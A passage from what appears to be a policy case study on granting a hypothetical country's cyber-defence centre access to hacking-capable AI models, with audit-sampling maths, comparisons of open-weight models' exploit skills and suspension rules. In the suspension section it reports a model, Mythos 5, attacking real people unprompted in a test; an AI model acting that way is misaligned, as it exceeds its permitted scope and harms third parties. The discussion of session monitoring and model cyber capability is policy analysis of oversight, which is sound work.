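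The filter would probably perform worse than these figures suggest, because Kestria's hackers are professionals who would describe a foreign mail server as a hospital's. If the filter caught only 20 per cent of such disguised sessions, 2 per cent of its alerts would be right. The reviewer should therefore use both the filter and random audits, since wording does not affect which sessions are picked at random.

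The reviewer can also concentrate on the riskiest work. Suppose 2,000 of the year's sessions produce a working exploit, and all ten misuse sessions are among them. If the reviewer reads 1,000 of those 2,000 at random, each misuse session has an even chance of selection, and the chance of reading at least one of the ten is 99.9 per cent. The 1 per cent audit took the same amount of work but had a 10 per cent chance of including one.

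All these calculations hold only if the reviewer recognises misuse on reading it. They also cover only misuse within a session, so they leave out cases where an analyst tells a hacker about a flaw outside the session.

### What the hackers could get without the centre

A leak from the centre matters only if it gives the hackers something they could not get elsewhere. They can already run an open-weight model on their own computers, with no vetting and no logs. One candidate is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) puts it in the class of models with 3 trillion parameters, or adjustable internal numbers. It needs expensive hardware, but an intelligence agency can afford that.

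Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training so that it would not extend what freely available models can do. The cuts had a modest effect on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The released model solved 81 per cent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3 per cent for the previous model, Kimi K3. Kestria's hackers could get around the cuts by using DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, which scored 85.7 per cent on the same test.

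In July, before K3.1 Pro existed, British and American government testers found a wide gap between Kimi K3 and the best American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes their joint tests. Given 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, Kimi K3 never wrote an exploit that let it run arbitrary code on the target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, and the best American models completed 28.5. But Kimi K3 did complete the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

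In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open models 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3, a later model from the Chinese company Z.ai, 6 to 7 months behind. Z.ai delayed publishing that model's weights by two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

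K-News' *DeepSeek почти сравнялась с секретной моделью OpenAI в тестах на кибервзлом* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model came just behind OpenAI's restricted Daybreak model at breaking into computer networks, in an experiment by the evaluation company Vals. This result is compatible with the wider gap on other tests if open models have nearly caught up at moving through weakly defended networks but still trail at writing new exploits for well-protected software. The British and American testers' simulated network had no active defenders, so success there is weaker evidence that a model could break into a guarded foreign ministry.

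Price will not stop the hackers either. AISI calculated that a long simulated attack cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus models, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far.

Blue-type access would therefore add little to what Kestria's hackers can do, and they would probably prefer a private model to one that an American company monitors. Red-type access would add much more, because its specialised models are ahead of the open ones in writing exploits for hard targets, where the hackers most need help. The lead is six months, and Red would give the hackers a new one each time the company released a better model.

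The comparison also weakens the centre's case for access, because its defenders could use Kimi or DeepSeek too. The company still has a reason to admit the centre, because if it turns to an open model, it will not owe anyone a report within seven days, and no outside reviewer will see its sessions.

### When to suspend access

If OpenAI's systems detect suspicious cyber activity above set thresholds, it may temporarily revoke a customer's access to the models concerned. If the customer gives each user a separate identifier, OpenAI may revoke only the affected user's access, after human review and warnings. Without such identifiers, the whole organisation can lose access. Separate identifiers also suit Kestria, because one analyst's dishonesty should not leave 40 hospitals without help.

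| What happens | Who loses access | What restores it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone uses another person's key | Both users | An explanation that the reviewer accepts |
| A session attacks a system outside the register | That user, at once | Evidence of an honest mistake, or of the owner's consent |
| The centre misses the seven-day deadline for a flaw | The whole team, for work on new flaws | A report to the maker and a check of earlier findings |
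| A log is missing or altered, or the centre refuses an audit | The whole centre | A full audit |
| An exploit from the centre's sessions appears in a real attack | The whole centre | A new application, unless the reviewer finds another source |
| Kestria puts the team under the hacking unit | The whole centre | A new application |

The analyst may not be at fault when a session reaches a target outside the register. In the British test in July 2026, Mythos 5 attacked real people without anyone telling it to. The company should stop the session whoever is at fault, then use the log to find out whether the analyst or the model chose the target.

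An exploit used in a real attack may not have come from the centre, since criminals could have built it from a published patch or found the same flaw with an open model. The reviewer would compare the code with the centre's logs and check whether the attack began before the software's maker knew about the flaw. The centre has to keep its logs for two years because an agency might wait months before using an exploit.

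The company gives no notice when it suspends access for misuse. If it has to suspend access for reasons unrelated to Kestria's conduct, such as a shortage of servers, it promises 90 days' notice so that the hospitals' defenders can move to another model.

### The tier Kestria gets

The company refuses the centre access to Red. The centre has a fairly good record with software makers, and its staff may be sincere, but the law requires them to share useful flaws with a director who commands hackers. With Red, they might have to share finished exploits as well.

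The 20 named users get Blue access for a year. They may analyse malware, respond to attacks, check patches, and review software that only Kestria uses. A flaw in the finance ministry's tax system would be little use to the Directorate's hackers, because no foreign government runs that system. The team may not search for new flaws in common routers or mail servers. Kestria gets only the results for those products, and the company reports the flaws directly to the makers. A partner firm with Red access tests the power grid, with the grid company's consent.

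Some useful flaws will still reach the hackers. The tax system almost certainly contains open-source components that thousands of other organisations use, so the team will sometimes find a flaw that can be exploited abroad. Other countries may also use the grid's controllers, and the centre will receive the partner firm's findings. The company accepts these leaks because they are narrower than what Red would allow, and because the hackers could find many of the same flaws with an open model.

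If Kestria's parliament exempts the centre from the duty to inform the director, and a year of audits finds no unexplained gaps, the company will let the team use Blue to study common products as well. To get Red, Kestria would also have to move the centre out of the Directorate, so that the defenders no longer report to the person who commands the hackers.

Kestria may resent these terms, since OpenAI promises Blue to every American county government it can verify. Kestria could reject the offer and run Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Directorate's premises, where both the centre and the hacking unit could use it.
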